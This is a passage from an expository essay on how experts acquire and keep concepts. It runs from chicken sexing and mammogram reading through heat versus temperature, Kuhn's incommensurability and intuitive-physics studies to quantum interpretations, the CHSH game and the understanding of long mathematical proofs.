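The cue for sexing chicks was relatively easy to state once researchers looked for it. It was a difference between shapes that everyone can already recognize and name, and it was in one place, which the expert could point to even though he had never written down a rule. When in doubt, sexers could also cut a chick open and learn at once whether their judgment was right.

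The mammogram cue has none of these advantages. It is faint and spread through the tissue, and a radiologist may wait three years to find out whether a hunch was correct. Radiologists often disagree with one another, so they may not be using the same cue. Researchers might still find a formula that states the concept for a statistician, but not in terms radiologists could use, because they can't calculate the lopsidedness of a brightness distribution by eye.

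People can sometimes pass on such a concept without stating it. Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023), in *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, trained 15 novices over nine sessions, telling them only which category each mammogram belonged to. Twelve of them improved on every type of mammogram, including those with no visible abnormality. *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* reports a similar result for 20 novices who learned to judge images of tissue under a microscope. Chicken sexers learned from live birds in much the same way. However, Raat reports in a doctoral thesis that the mammogram novices had not significantly retained the skill after seven to ten days.

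Another option is to change the image. Raat found that certain filters emphasizing fine detail strengthened the signal in mammograms from women at risk of future cancer. If this result holds up, radiologists could see the cue more clearly without anyone having to describe it.

Polanyi discussed a similar aid for witnesses who could not describe a face. The police gave them pictures of noses, mouths and other features, and the witnesses put the face together by choosing the ones that matched. He pointed out that this made only part of their knowledge explicit, because a witness still could not say how she knew which nose was right.

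## How scientific concepts replace everyday ones

Physics students, unlike trainee chicken sexers, who have no earlier theory of the bead to give up, have spent years watching things fall, cool down and roll to a stop, and their concepts already explain most of what they have seen. Learning that mercury freezes at −39°C adds a fact to those concepts, but learning that heat and temperature are different is conceptual change, because a student who starts with one concept has to end up with two.

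### When heat and temperature were one

Temperature is how hot something is, while heat is an amount of energy that moves from hotter things to cooler ones. A spark from a sparkler is much hotter than a bath, but it contains so little material that it can warm almost nothing. Warming an object takes

heat = mass × specific heat × rise in temperature,

where the specific heat is the amount that warms one gram of the material by one degree.

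The Accademia del Cimento, a scientific society in Florence, experimented with thermometers from 1657 to 1667. The psychologists Marianne Wiser and Susan Carey argued in 1983 that its members had a single concept that mixed heat with temperature. The members thought of fire as a source that sent heat into things and ice as a source that sent cold, and a thermometer showed them how strongly the source was acting. They therefore had no reason to distinguish how much heat a body took in from how hot it became. Wiser and Carey may make the members sound too united, since some followed Aristotle on what heat and cold were and others preferred mechanical explanations. But people who disagree about the nature of heat can still all fail to distinguish it from temperature.

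The Scottish chemist Joseph Black separated heat from temperature around 1760. *After chemistry and electricity, heat* traces his discovery of specific heat to earlier experiments, one of them by Daniel Fahrenheit, in which water and mercury had different heating effects. Black never published this work, but he taught it in lectures, using the example of mixing equal volumes of water at 100°F and mercury at 150°F. If equal volumes took equal heat to warm by a degree, the mixture would settle at 125°F. Black put it at 120°F (modern values give about 116°F). On his figures, the heat that left the mercury lowered its temperature by 30 degrees but raised the water's by only 20, so the same amount of heat can produce different changes in temperature. Black also found that melting ice absorbs a lot of heat without getting any warmer, which sounds contradictory to anyone who has a single concept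 for heat and temperature.

Students often start much as the Florentines did. When told that two cups of water are each at 10 degrees, many primary-school children calculate that the mixture will be at 20, as if temperature were an amount. Wiser found that high-school students thought a thermometer measured heat.

In *Cognitive Science and Science Education* (1986), Carey describes a paradox in science teaching. People understand a new sentence by relating it to concepts they already have, but science teachers want to give them concepts they don't have. A student who doesn't yet distinguish heat from temperature will interpret both words with the same concept, so the statement that melting ice takes in heat at a constant temperature will make no sense to her.

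Conceptual change can merge concepts as well as split them. Aristotle explained natural motions, such as a stone falling or smoke rising, differently from violent ones, such as a person pushing a cart. Galileo merged the two kinds, and he split Aristotle's concept of speed into average speed and speed at an instant. Carey argues that such changes come in groups, along with changes in what a theory covers and in what counts as an explanation.

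### When the sun was a planet

The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn became interested in these changes as a physics student in the 1940s, when Aristotle's physics seemed to him full of nonsense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Aristotle's physics suddenly made sense to him when he took "motion" to include growth and decay as well as movement from place to place. In 1962 Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend each described some successive theories as incommensurable. The word comes from geometry, where the side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. Two theories are incommensurable if they can't both be translated into a shared vocabulary without loss.

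Kuhn uses the word "planet" to show how meaning is lost when one concept replaces another. In Ptolemy's astronomy, the planets orbit the Earth and include the sun, while in Copernicus's they orbit the sun and include the Earth. A follower of Ptolemy who read "planets orbit the sun" with his own meaning of "planet" would take it to imply that the sun orbits itself.

Kuhn thought a follower of Ptolemy could not keep his own concept of a planet ("planet-P") and add the Copernican one ("planet-C") beside it. He would have to replace the old concept, because of what Kuhn called the no-overlap principle. Under this principle, two terms for kinds of thing within one theory cannot share members unless one kind falls entirely inside the other, as dogs fall inside mammals. Mars would be both a planet-P and a planet-C, while the sun would be only a planet-P and the Earth only a planet-C. The overlap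 matters because each term comes with laws, so anyone who applied both to Mars would have to expect it to circle both the Earth and the sun.

Mass is the other standard example. Shapere (1998), in *Incommensurability*, takes Kuhn and Feyerabend to mean that Newton's and Einstein's concepts of mass are too different to be compared at all. But Kuhn repeatedly denied that incommensurable theories are incomparable, and he later limited the problem to small groups of terms that people have to learn together. Followers of Ptolemy and Copernicus, for example, could both point to Mars and check whose tables gave its position more accurately.

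The philosopher Donald Davidson objected in 1974 that Kuhn was very good at explaining, in modern English, how people thought before a scientific revolution, so the old concepts can't have been untranslatable. Philip Kitcher argued this in more detail using the chemist Joseph Priestley, who called a gas he had made "dephlogisticated air". The phrase means air without phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released. Phlogiston doesn't exist, so in some of Priestley's sentences the phrase refers to nothing. But when he described breathing the gas, he was talking about oxygen. Kitcher concluded that a historian can translate Priestley by choosing the right modern term for each sentence.

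Kuhn replied that explaining a concept is different from translating it. He withdrew his earlier comparison of the historian to a translator and said that the historian learns a second language, becomes bilingual and has to keep the two languages apart. Someone can learn a language without being able to translate it into her first one. Kitcher's example partly supports this reply, since his historian has to understand Priestley's theory before she can tell which sentences are about oxygen.

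Davidson's objection works against the claim that people on one side of a scientific revolution cannot understand those on the other, but it doesn't show that every old statement has a modern equivalent. Kuhn's later answer makes incommensurability a much less dramatic idea than it first seemed, because a concept that has no translation into a person's present vocabulary may still take only a few minutes to learn, as Ptolemy's "planet" does.

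### Balls, cliffs and curved tubes

In the early 1980s the psychologist Michael McCloskey asked people to predict how moving objects would travel. In one problem, which Carey describes, a ball rolls off a frictionless cliff at 50 miles an hour. It should keep moving forward at the same speed while falling faster and faster, so its path is a parabola. Most people drew roughly a parabola, but about a quarter drew a path that ended in a straight drop, sometimes after a stretch of purely horizontal flight. This group said that the force carrying the ball forward ran out and gravity took over.

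McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green also showed undergraduates a curved tube lying flat and asked them to draw the path a ball would take after being shot through it. The ball would leave in a straight line, but many students drew a path that kept curving. More than half of the students, including many who had taken physics, made serious mistakes on problems of this kind. In other experiments, about half of the participants thought that a ball dropped by someone walking would fall straight down. It actually moves forward as it falls. The mistake may arise because the ball does fall straight down relative to the walker's body.

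John Clement asked students to draw the forces on a tossed coin on its way up. Once the coin leaves the hand, the only force on it, apart from a little air resistance, is gravity. Even students with a year of college physics commonly added an upward force from the throw. They believed that motion needs a force, whereas in Newton's theory only a change in motion does. McCloskey thought the participants in his own studies had a coherent theory, similar to the medieval theory that a push gives an object an "impetus" that gradually fades.

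Carey thinks students like these have to build a new system of concepts, because force, mass and acceleration depend on one another for their meaning. In her later work, she suggests how they can do this without already having the concepts. A student first learns the new words mainly through their relations to one another, as in force = mass × acceleration, with little understanding of what they mean. Analogies, models and worked problems then gradually give the words fuller meaning. This is a plausible solution to the teacher's paradox, and it explains why students can often recite a formula long before they can use it sensibly.

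Michelene Chi's explanation is that students have put a concept in the wrong category. They think of heat as a substance, which a coat can keep in and a body can run out of, while physicists treat it as a process. The mistake is hard to correct because students may not have the right category yet. In 2006 James Slotta and Chi tested this by giving students general training about such processes, without mentioning electricity, before they read about electric current. These students learned more from the text than students without the training.

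Chi's account, however, covers a different change from the one Black made. Black's mixing calculation works even if one thinks of heat as a fluid that passes from mercury to water, so a person can separate heat from temperature and still put heat in the wrong category.

Andrea diSessa thinks most students have many small intuitions from experience, which he calls phenomenological primitives, rather than a theory. One is that being closer to a source makes its effect stronger. This is true of a stove, but many people also use it to explain summer, which they think comes when the Earth is nearest the sun. The Earth is nearest in January. The intuition isn't false, but on diSessa's view, students need to learn when it applies, and they gradually organize such intuitions into something more like a theory.

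If students had a single theory of impetus, they should make the same mistake wherever the theory applies. But in 1986 Mary Kaiser, John Jonides and Joanne Alexander found that people who drew a curved path for the ball leaving the tube often knew that water leaves a curved hose in a straight line. This is harder for McCloskey to explain than for diSessa. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* (2023) describes a recent theory that people's experience gives them a fairly accurate picture of how objects behave, and that many of the errors in early studies came from abstract and unrealistic tasks.

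Özdemir and Clark (2007) warn in *An Overview of Conceptual Change Theories*, though, that it would be a caricature to say diSessa's side believes in random, unconnected pieces. The pieces can constrain one another enough to produce stable mistakes. The hose result also has little bearing on heat and temperature, because students who have only one concept for both cannot fix the problem by learning when to apply it.

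### Old concepts under time pressure

If students rebuilt their old concepts into new ones, the old ones should be gone. Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel tested this by asking people to judge statements as quickly as they could. Some statements had the same answer in the everyday view and in science, while others had different answers. Their statements about heat included these:

| Statement | Everyday view | Science |
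|---|---|---|
| Ovens produce heat | True | True |
| Rain produces heat | False | False |
| Coats produce heat | True | False |
| Pressure produces heat | False | True |

Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, gave 65 undergraduates 200 statements from ten subjects to judge. On thermodynamics, the students got 85% right when the everyday and scientific views agreed, taking 3.6 seconds on average, and 61% right when the views conflicted, taking 4.2 seconds. They were less accurate and slower on conflicting statements in all ten subjects. The slowdown was reliable in eight subjects, or in nine when the researchers counted only correct answers. The slow correct answers matter most because the students gave the scientific answer but still seemed to hesitate.

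The effect held up in a larger version, which had 150 students according to Scientific American. Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, report that the conflict appeared for 86% of that version's 50 concepts.

These experiments have weaknesses. "Pressure produces heat" may be a harder sentence than "ovens produce heat", whether or not an old concept interferes. Some of the answers scored as correct are debatable. The researchers counted "fire is composed of matter" as false, although a flame contains hot gas. In the smaller study, students got only 50% of the conflicting statements about mechanics right and 47% of those about evolution. Many of them probably hadn't learned the scientific concepts, so their answers can't show what happens to old concepts afterwards.

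Better evidence that old concepts last for decades comes from people with Alzheimer's disease. Young children tend to judge whether something is alive by whether it moves, so they count the sun as alive but not trees. Deborah Zaitchik and Gregg Solomon found that many Alzheimer's patients made the same mistakes without time pressure, while healthy people of the same age didn't. The patients performed normally on equally demanding questions about physical objects, so general confusion probably doesn't explain the mistakes.

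### Scientists who know better

To look for a similar effect in professional scientists, Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston asked physical scientists from leading American universities to judge explanations of natural phenomena, some with a time limit of a few seconds and some without (*Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, 2013). The test included unwarranted explanations by purpose, such as the claim that moss forms around rocks to stop soil erosion. Under the time limit, scientists accepted more of these explanations but still judged the control statements accurately. The scientists accepted fewer of them than undergraduates or other people their age did, but in a second experiment they did no better than humanities scholars. Education in general therefore seems to help more than training in science.

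Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, point out that several studies of experts, including Shtulman's own, tested them on subjects outside their expertise. A physicist, for example, may have thought no harder about moss than a historian has. Shtulman and Kelsey Harrington had tested 48 older adults, including ten science professors, and found a larger delay than in students on statements where science and intuition conflict. Even the professors showed the delay, but nobody is a professional in all ten subjects tested. Older people also respond more slowly in general, which could by itself make the delay larger.

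*An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics* (Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues, 2021) largely avoided this problem by testing 25 physicists on physics as well as biology. It also matched the conflicting and non-conflicting statements for content and length.

| Subject | Correct, views agree | Correct, views conflict | Extra time when views conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 96% | 81% | 0.64 seconds |
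| Biology | 90% | 76% | 0.27 seconds |

The delay was more than twice as long in the physicists' own field, although the two sets of statements may have differed in other ways. Years of professional work had evidently not removed it. Brain scans showed more activity in frontal regions that people use to suppress a tempting response. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues warn that these regions are also active during many other mental processes, so the scans are consistent with physicists suppressing an everyday concept but can't prove it.

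More recent results mostly agree. *Neural Mechanisms of Inhibition in Scientific Reasoning* (2024) used near-infrared light to measure brain activity in 30 science students. The students were less accurate on conflicting statements and slower to reject appealing false ones, but not reliably slower to accept true ones that sounded wrong.

Shtulman and Young tried to remove the conflict by teaching. They gave 138 undergraduates a seven-minute lesson on either living things or matter that directly addressed common mistakes. On the topic students were taught, the gap in accuracy between ordinary and counterintuitive statements fell from 10 percentage points to 4. The delay also shrank slightly, but no more than on the untaught topic, so this change probably came only from practice at the task. The lesson seems to have helped students choose the scientific answer without removing the everyday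 one.

Teaching can also create new mistakes. Potvin, Chastenay and colleagues (2023) tested 953 people and report in *An understanding of falling bodies across schooling and experience* that some misconceptions about falling objects get stronger with training, and that physics teachers probably help spread them. Many students learn that all objects fall at the same rate and forget that this holds only without air. One physics-education researcher made this mistake in his own test. He asked which of two same-sized balls, weighing 5 and 50 pounds, would land first from a roof, and counted "at the same time" as correct. The heavier ball lands first because the same air resistance slows it less, so a child who thinks that heavy things fall faster would answer correctly.

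Everyday concepts survive partly because they are often good enough. An astronomer can plan a walk around when the sun goes down, and a physicist can put on a warm coat without thinking about which way heat flows. Each uses the everyday concept many times a week, so it is unlikely to fade.

Experts therefore usually gain a second way of thinking and keep the first, somewhat as Kuhn's historian becomes bilingual. This is a large part of why they can still talk to laypeople. A physics teacher who is still somewhat drawn to the wrong answer about the coin is more likely to see why her students give it. She still has to work out how to explain the right answer, which is harder for something like a quantum state, because her students have no everyday concept to start from.

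## Quantum mechanics and the loss of pictures

The physicists who created quantum mechanics, the theory of how atoms, electrons and light behave, had no everyday concept to start from, and neither do students today. Earlier physicists could usually picture what their equations described. Between 1925 and 1927, several leading physicists gave up on picturing atoms, while others objected that nobody could really understand a theory unless they could picture what it described.

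### From orbits to tables

In Niels Bohr's model of the atom, published in 1913, electrons circle a nucleus like planets. They can occupy only certain orbits, and an atom gives off light when an electron jumps to a lower one. The jump was already hard to imagine, because the electron was never between the two orbits. The model explained the light from hydrogen but worked poorly for other elements.

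Werner Heisenberg dropped the orbits in 1925. He argued that an electron's position in the atom, and the time it took to orbit, were apparently impossible to observe. Physicists could measure only the frequency and brightness of the light the atom emitted. As *From Heisenberg and Schrödinger to the P vs. NP Problem* (2025) explains, he replaced the electron's path with a table of numbers. None of these numbers gives the electron's location. One might describe the jump from the third state to the second, and the square of that number's size determines how bright the resulting light is.

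Max Born recognized these tables as matrices, which mathematicians already knew how to multiply. The order of multiplication matters:

qp − pq = iħ,

where q is the table for position, p is the table for momentum, i is the square root of −1 and ħ is a tiny constant of nature. If position and momentum were ordinary numbers, the left-hand side would be zero.

Heisenberg's argument about observation was weaker than it sounded. *Between classical and quantum* calls it a red herring. *On the verge of Umdeutung in Minnesota* recounts Heisenberg's memory of Einstein telling him that theory determines what people can observe. A better reason to abandon the orbits was that they didn't work for most atoms.

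### Waves in too many dimensions

In early 1926 Erwin Schrödinger published a rival theory that offered a picture of the atom. He treated an electron in an atom as a vibrating cloud of charge, which produces only certain frequencies of light, much as a violin string produces only certain notes. He also showed that his theory was mathematically equivalent to Heisenberg's. Many physicists preferred Schrödinger's version, partly because it made calculations for the hydrogen atom much easier.

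Schrödinger thought that understanding required pictures. De Haro and de Regt (2018), in *A Precipice Below Which Lies Absurdity?*, quote his view that people can think only in terms of space and time, and that "what we cannot comprehend within it we cannot understand at all." Heisenberg told a colleague that what Schrödinger wrote about picturing atoms was *Mist*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Uncertainty Principle* lists translations ranging from "junk" to "bullshit".

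Schrödinger's picture works for one electron, whose wave has a value at every point in ordinary space. With two electrons, the wave has a value for every pair of positions, so it needs six coordinates instead of three. The six electrons of a carbon atom need 18. Physicists call this abstract space configuration space. *Historical Debates over the Physical Reality of the Wave Function* (Barandes, 2026) quotes a May 1926 letter in which Hendrik Lorentz told Schrödinger that he preferred waves to matrices when there were only three coordinates, but couldn't interpret the waves physically when there were more. Einstein complained that a field in such a space did not "smell like something real".

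Schrödinger thought he could bring the waves back into ordinary space by calculating how each electron's charge was spread out, regardless of where the others were, and adding the results together. This leaves out how the electrons' positions are related. Suppose there are two electrons and two boxes. In one state, measurements always find the electrons in different boxes. In another, all four arrangements are equally likely. In both states, each electron has a 50% chance of being in each box, so Schrödinger's method gives the same cloud of charge. Splitting Halford's list of who plays which game where into separate facts loses information in the same way.

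In 1928 Schrödinger publicly gave up the view that the wave in configuration space was physically real. Barandes finds that Einstein, Bohr, Heisenberg, Born and the other founders of quantum mechanics all rejected it too, although they agreed on little else. Physicists went on using the waves. *Schroedinger's Equation at 100* (2026) calls them the best visualization tool in quantum theory, but warns against mistaking the picture for reality.

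### Bohr's complementarity

The German word at the centre of this dispute, *anschaulich*, literally means "visualizable" but can also mean "intelligible". In 1927 Heisenberg took advantage of this ambiguity by proposing that people have an *anschaulich* understanding of a theory if they can see roughly what will happen in simple experiments and that the theory contains no contradictions.

Heisenberg's main example was a microscope. To find an electron's position precisely, a physicist has to use light with a short wavelength, but such light knocks the electron harder and less predictably. The more precisely she knows its position, the less precisely she can know its momentum. This is the uncertainty principle. Readers can follow the example without knowing about matrices.

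The example is still a picture, and it is slightly misleading because it suggests that the electron had an exact position and momentum all along and that the light disturbed them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Copenhagen Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, Bohr stopped talking about disturbance in the mid-1930s, apparently for this reason.

Bohr had presented his own answer, complementarity, at Como in 1927. In his later, mature version, an experiment to measure position excludes one to measure momentum, and neither property is well defined apart from the experiment that measures it. Bohr thought physicists need both concepts to tell one another in plain language what they did and saw, but can't combine the results into one picture of an electron. He regarded the mathematics as symbolic, meaning that it predicts results without depicting anything. He thought the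 old concepts kept their meaning but applied to fewer situations, so he would not have called the old and new physics incommensurable.

Bohr never defined complementarity precisely. At first he also applied it to waves and particles, but he quietly dropped this version within ten years. Electrons sent through two slits show both kinds of behaviour in one experiment. Each electron makes a single dot on the screen, as a particle would, but the dots gradually build up the striped pattern of a wave.

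### A game for two players

Someone who dislikes Bohr's answer might still hope that particles have definite properties at all times and that physicists just can't find out what they are. In 1964 John Bell found a way to test the most natural version of this idea. The simplest form of his argument is the CHSH game, named after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt.

Two players, Alice and Bob, agree on a strategy and then go to separate rooms, where they can't communicate. A referee sends each of them a question, either 0 or 1, chosen at random. Each player answers 0 or 1. If both questions were 1, the players win by giving different answers. Otherwise, they win by giving the same answer.

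Cleve, Høyer and colleagues (2010), in *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies*, give the best possible score for players with only a pre-agreed plan as 75%. Such a plan consists of four answers. Call Alice's answers to the two questions A0 and A1, and Bob's B0 and B1. To win every time, they would need all of the following:

- A0 = B0
- A0 = B1
- A1 = B0
- A1 ≠ B1

The first three lines make all four answers equal, which contradicts the last, so every plan fails for at least one of the four equally likely pairs of questions. The players can win 75% of the time by always answering 0. Randomizing their answers doesn't help, because that is the same as choosing a plan at random, and no plan wins more than 75% of the time.

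Alice and Bob can do better if they share entangled photons, which are particles of light whose joint quantum state can't be described as a separate state for each. In every round, the players take one photon each from the same pair. Each player sends their photon to a polarizing filter and answers 0 if it passes through and 1 if it doesn't. For the right kind of pair, the chance that the two answers match is the square of the cosine of the angle between the filters. Alice sets her filter at 0° for question 0 and 45° for question 1. Bob sets his at 22.5° for question 0 and −22.5° for question 1.

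| Alice's question | Bob's question | Angle between filters | Chance of matching | Answers should be | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22.5° | 85% | the same | 85% |
| 0 | 1 | 22.5° | 85% | the same | 85% |
| 1 | 0 | 22.5° | 85% | the same | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 67.5° | 15% | different | 85% |

No quantum strategy can beat this 85%. The players also can't use the photons to send messages, because each sees 0 and 1 equally often whatever the other does. But their inability to send messages doesn't explain the 85% limit. *Nonlocal Games Through Communication Complexity and Quantum Cryptography* (2025) describes an imaginary device that would win every round without letting the players communicate.

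The photons can't work like a pair of gloves posted to different cities in separate boxes. Whoever opens one box immediately knows which glove is in the other, because each glove was left- or right-handed all along. If each photon carried a ready answer to either question, and nothing done to one could affect the other, Alice and Bob would win at most 75% of the time. Many experiments of this type with entangled particles have given results that agree with quantum mechanics, so a better imagination would not be enough to rescue this particular picture.

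### What each interpretation gives up

Other pictures remain possible, but each gives up at least one assumption behind the 75% limit. These assumptions are that a photon's result depends only on what it carries and what happens to it locally, that each measurement has a single result, and that the referee's questions have nothing to do with how the photons started out. An interpretation of quantum mechanics (an account of what the mathematics means) can keep all three only if it doesn't describe the photons at all.

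Gibney (2025), in *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?*, reports the largest survey of which interpretations physicists prefer. *Nature* emailed more than 15,000 researchers who had recently published papers involving quantum mechanics, invited people at a conference marking the theory's centenary, and received 1,101 responses.

| Interpretation | What its supporters give up | Share |
|---|---|---|
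| Copenhagen (based on Bohr and Heisenberg) | Properties that exist before anyone measures them | 36% |
| Epistemic | Quantum states that describe the world and not just someone's information | 17% |
| Many worlds | A single result for each measurement | 15% |
| Pilot wave | The rule that nothing can instantly affect something far away | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | The same rule, and the exact form of Schrödinger's equation | 4% |
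| Relational | Quantum states that belong to one object on its own | 4% |
| Superdeterminism | Questions that are independent of the photons | 1% |

Most of the others wrote in a different answer or chose none of these. (*Nature* later admitted that it had wrongly grouped many worlds with another interpretation, consistent histories.)

Supporters of the Copenhagen interpretation hold that each photon's result is random until someone measures it. But independent random results would not beat 75% either, so supporters also have to accept that nothing about the individual photons explains why their results match so often.

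Supporters of the pilot-wave theory keep the most familiar picture, in which particles have definite positions and paths. But the wave that guides the particles is Schrödinger's, so it still exists in configuration space. Louis de Broglie, who first proposed the theory, abandoned it for about twenty years, partly because he couldn't accept such a wave as real. David Bohm revived the theory in the 1950s and accepted the wave as real.

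### How far physicists disagree

Earlier polls were much smaller. *A Snapshot of Foundational Attitudes Toward Quantum Mechanics* (2013) reports the answers to 16 multiple-choice questions given to people at a conference in Austria, and Sommer (2013), in *Another Survey of Foundational Attitudes Towards Quantum Mechanics*, polled a meeting in the Black Forest. Both warned that their samples were not representative. Sivasundaram and Nielsen (2016), in *Surveying the Attitudes of Physicists Concerning Foundational Issues of Quantum Mechanics*, contacted 1,234 physicists at eight universities and got 149 replies. *Has Anything Changed?* (2025) considers their survey the most representative of the past polls. According to *Notes on Crowther and the "Interpretation" of Quantum Mechanics* (2025), 39% of their respondents preferred the Copenhagen interpretation and 36% had no preference.

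Only about 6% of *Nature*'s respondents said that they preferred none of the interpretations, didn't know, or saw no need for one. Physicists probably didn't become so much more opinionated in nine years. In the *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (2025), which covered many other topics, 33% of 81 people had no opinion. At most about 7% of the people *Nature* emailed replied, and those with no opinion probably had less reason to reply. *Nature*'s survey is good evidence that physicists disagree, but it probably exaggerates how many of them have taken a side.

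Even those who took a side were often unsure. Only 24% of *Nature*'s respondents thought their preferred interpretation was correct, while the rest considered it adequate or useful. When asked about the wave function, the mathematical description of a quantum state, 47% called it a tool for prediction, 36% said it represents reality at least partly, and 8% said it describes people's beliefs. Supporters of Copenhagen were also divided, with 29% saying the wave function represents something real. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports that 31% of respondents said an unobserved electron passes through both slits, 14% said it does not, and 48% said the question was meaningless.

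CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) found a similar range of views at every career stage, so the disagreement probably won't end when an older generation retires.

### Understanding as a skill

Some experts conclude from these answers that many physicists calculate without understanding. Renato Renner, a theoretical physicist, told *Nature* that many researchers use the theory without engaging deeply with what it means, an approach known as "shut up and calculate", though he added that there is nothing wrong with this. The philosopher Elise Crull said of Copenhagen's popularity, "My feeling is that physicists haven't reflected." Paul Dirac, another of the theory's founders, defended something like this approach in his 1930 textbook, writing that the only object of theoretical physics is to calculate results that people can compare with experiments.

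The philosopher Henk de Regt thinks understanding is a skill. A student who answers "the greenhouse effect" when asked why the Earth is warming has named the cause, but she understands it only if she can apply it to particular cases and work out what follows. De Haro and de Regt propose that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognize its characteristic consequences without exact calculations. Heisenberg proposed a similar test in 1927.

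In the CHSH game, a physicist would pass the test if she could see, without calculating any cosines, that turning Bob's filter towards Alice's makes their answers match more often. She would fail if she could only put numbers into the formula. The test therefore distinguishes people who have a feel for the theory from people who only follow its rules, a distinction missing from "shut up and calculate".

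De Haro and de Regt regard visualization as one tool for acquiring this skill. It often works very well, as the success of Schrödinger's waves showed, but other tools can serve the same purpose. In 1948 Richard Feynman introduced diagrams that help physicists organize calculations about particles. The lines look like the paths of particles but don't represent what physically happens. Physicists were confused at first about how to use the diagrams, and learned mainly by working with people who already knew how. Within a few years physicists were generally using them.

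De Haro and de Regt also argue that people could understand even a theory with no space or time at its most basic level. Some physicists expect a quantum theory of gravity to be like this. Not everyone accepts such ideas. When the philosopher John Earman argued that, at a deep level of Einstein's theory of gravity, no physical quantity changes over time, Tim Maudlin replied that the reasoning was formally correct and completely crazy. Earman suggested that Maudlin might need to retrain his intuitions.

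De Regt is probably right that people can understand how to use quantum mechanics without picturing what it describes. But two physicists can both pass his test and still disagree about whether the electron goes through both slits. Schrödinger wanted a theory that described what happens in the atom, and skill at using the mathematics doesn't provide that description. Most physicists seem to want one too, since 86% of *Nature*'s respondents thought it valuable to try to interpret the mathematics in a physical or intuitive way.

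### Physics concepts in the brain

Psychologists have looked for signs that physicists think differently about concepts they can't picture. Mason, Schumacher and Just (2021), in *The neuroscience of advanced scientific concepts*, scanned the brains of ten physics professors while they thought about each of 45 concepts for four seconds, six times over. Some were classical, such as velocity and torque, and others were "post-classical", such as the wave function, dark matter and the multiverse. Post-classical concepts are generally harder to visualize and less like anything in ordinary life.

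A computer program learned each professor's patterns of brain activity from some of the scans, then ranked the 45 concepts by how well each fitted a new pattern. The right concept ranked about 11th on average, compared with 23rd for guessing. The program also did better than chance when it learned from nine professors and was tested on the tenth, so different physicists' brains represent these concepts in partly similar ways.

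Mason and colleagues then looked for the main ways the patterns varied and found four they could interpret: whether a concept has a measurable size, how closely it is tied to mathematical formulas, whether it involves waves or repetition, and whether it is classical or post-classical. Post-classical concepts produced more activity in regions that other studies have linked to hypothetical reasoning, weighing evidence, thinking about causes and managing large bodies of knowledge.

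The evidence for the last of these four is the weakest. It appeared only in a second round of analysis, and when other physicists rated how classical each concept was, their ratings correlated at just 0.35 with the brain data across all 45 concepts. The post-classical list also mixes concepts that are hard to picture with ones that are merely speculative, such as the multiverse. Mason and colleagues acknowledge that one brain region can serve many mental processes, which is a usual problem with brain scans.

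The wave function scored high on the measure for waves and repetition, along with light and radio waves. Physicists may still think of it partly as an ordinary wave, as in Schrödinger's picture, even though it exists in configuration space. However, the professors had written down a few properties of each concept before the scan, and the word "wave" in the name could have been enough to produce this result.

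### A concept people can learn

Laypeople aren't trained in quantum mechanics, and nobody can picture it. Some of what physicists need to know to use it is also unstated. De Haro and de Regt point out that a physicist applying the theory to a real hydrogen atom has to choose what to simplify, and that students learn to do this through practice because no set of rules covers it. People can still learn quantum mechanics, since universities teach it to undergraduates.

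Better teaching has made quantum mechanics much easier to learn. A Czech *Translation of Werner Heisenberg's Paper "Quantum-Theoretical Reinterpretation of Kinematic and Mechanical Relations"* (2021) notes that even some of the most accomplished theoretical physicists have found his 1925 reasoning incomprehensible. Yet it suggests ways to use parts of Heisenberg's paper to teach undergraduates and advanced secondary-school students, who have the advantage of a century of clearer explanations.

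People can learn every interpretation in the table, and physicists who reject one can usually explain it well, so their lasting disagreement is weak evidence that the true account of the quantum world is beyond human capacity. They can't settle the matter mainly because the interpretations make almost the same predictions, so experiments have given them little reason to choose. That may change, and 58% of *Nature*'s respondents expected experiments to help decide.

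## Proofs that few mathematicians can follow

Physicists can disagree about what an electron does between measurements and still agree on what the next experiment will show. Mathematicians can test a claim about infinitely many cases on examples, but only a proof can show that it is true. A few proofs are so long, or use such unfamiliar concepts, that hardly anyone has followed them from beginning to end.

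### Certifying and explaining

Mathematicians expect a proof to certify that a theorem is true and to explain why. One short argument can do both for a simple theorem, such as that the first n odd numbers add up to n² (for example, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9). The algebra n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)² certifies this by carrying the result from each n to the next. Anyone who pictures a square of dots growing by an L-shaped border of 2n + 1 dots can see why it is true.

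With longer proofs, mathematicians can have much of the explanation before they have certification. In 1993 Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Experts soon believed the proof because they understood its main ideas, long before they could check the details. The details contained an error. Wiles needed help from his former student Richard Taylor to repair it, and the 129-page proof appeared in 1995 (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*).

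In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston argued that a mathematician's job is to advance human understanding, and that understanding passes between people mainly through informal contact. A specialist can often explain a new proof to another in the same subfield in minutes, with gestures, sketches and half-finished sentences. The same proof takes an hour as a lecture, and as a paper it may run to 15 or 20 pages and take hours or days to read. Someone outside the subfield may be unable to follow the paper, because its author has assumed ways of thinking that specialists share but seldom write down.

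Thurston had learned this from his early work on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He proved one theorem after another, and within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject. He thought he had given them results but not the ways of thinking behind them. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching people how he thought, and that subject grew.

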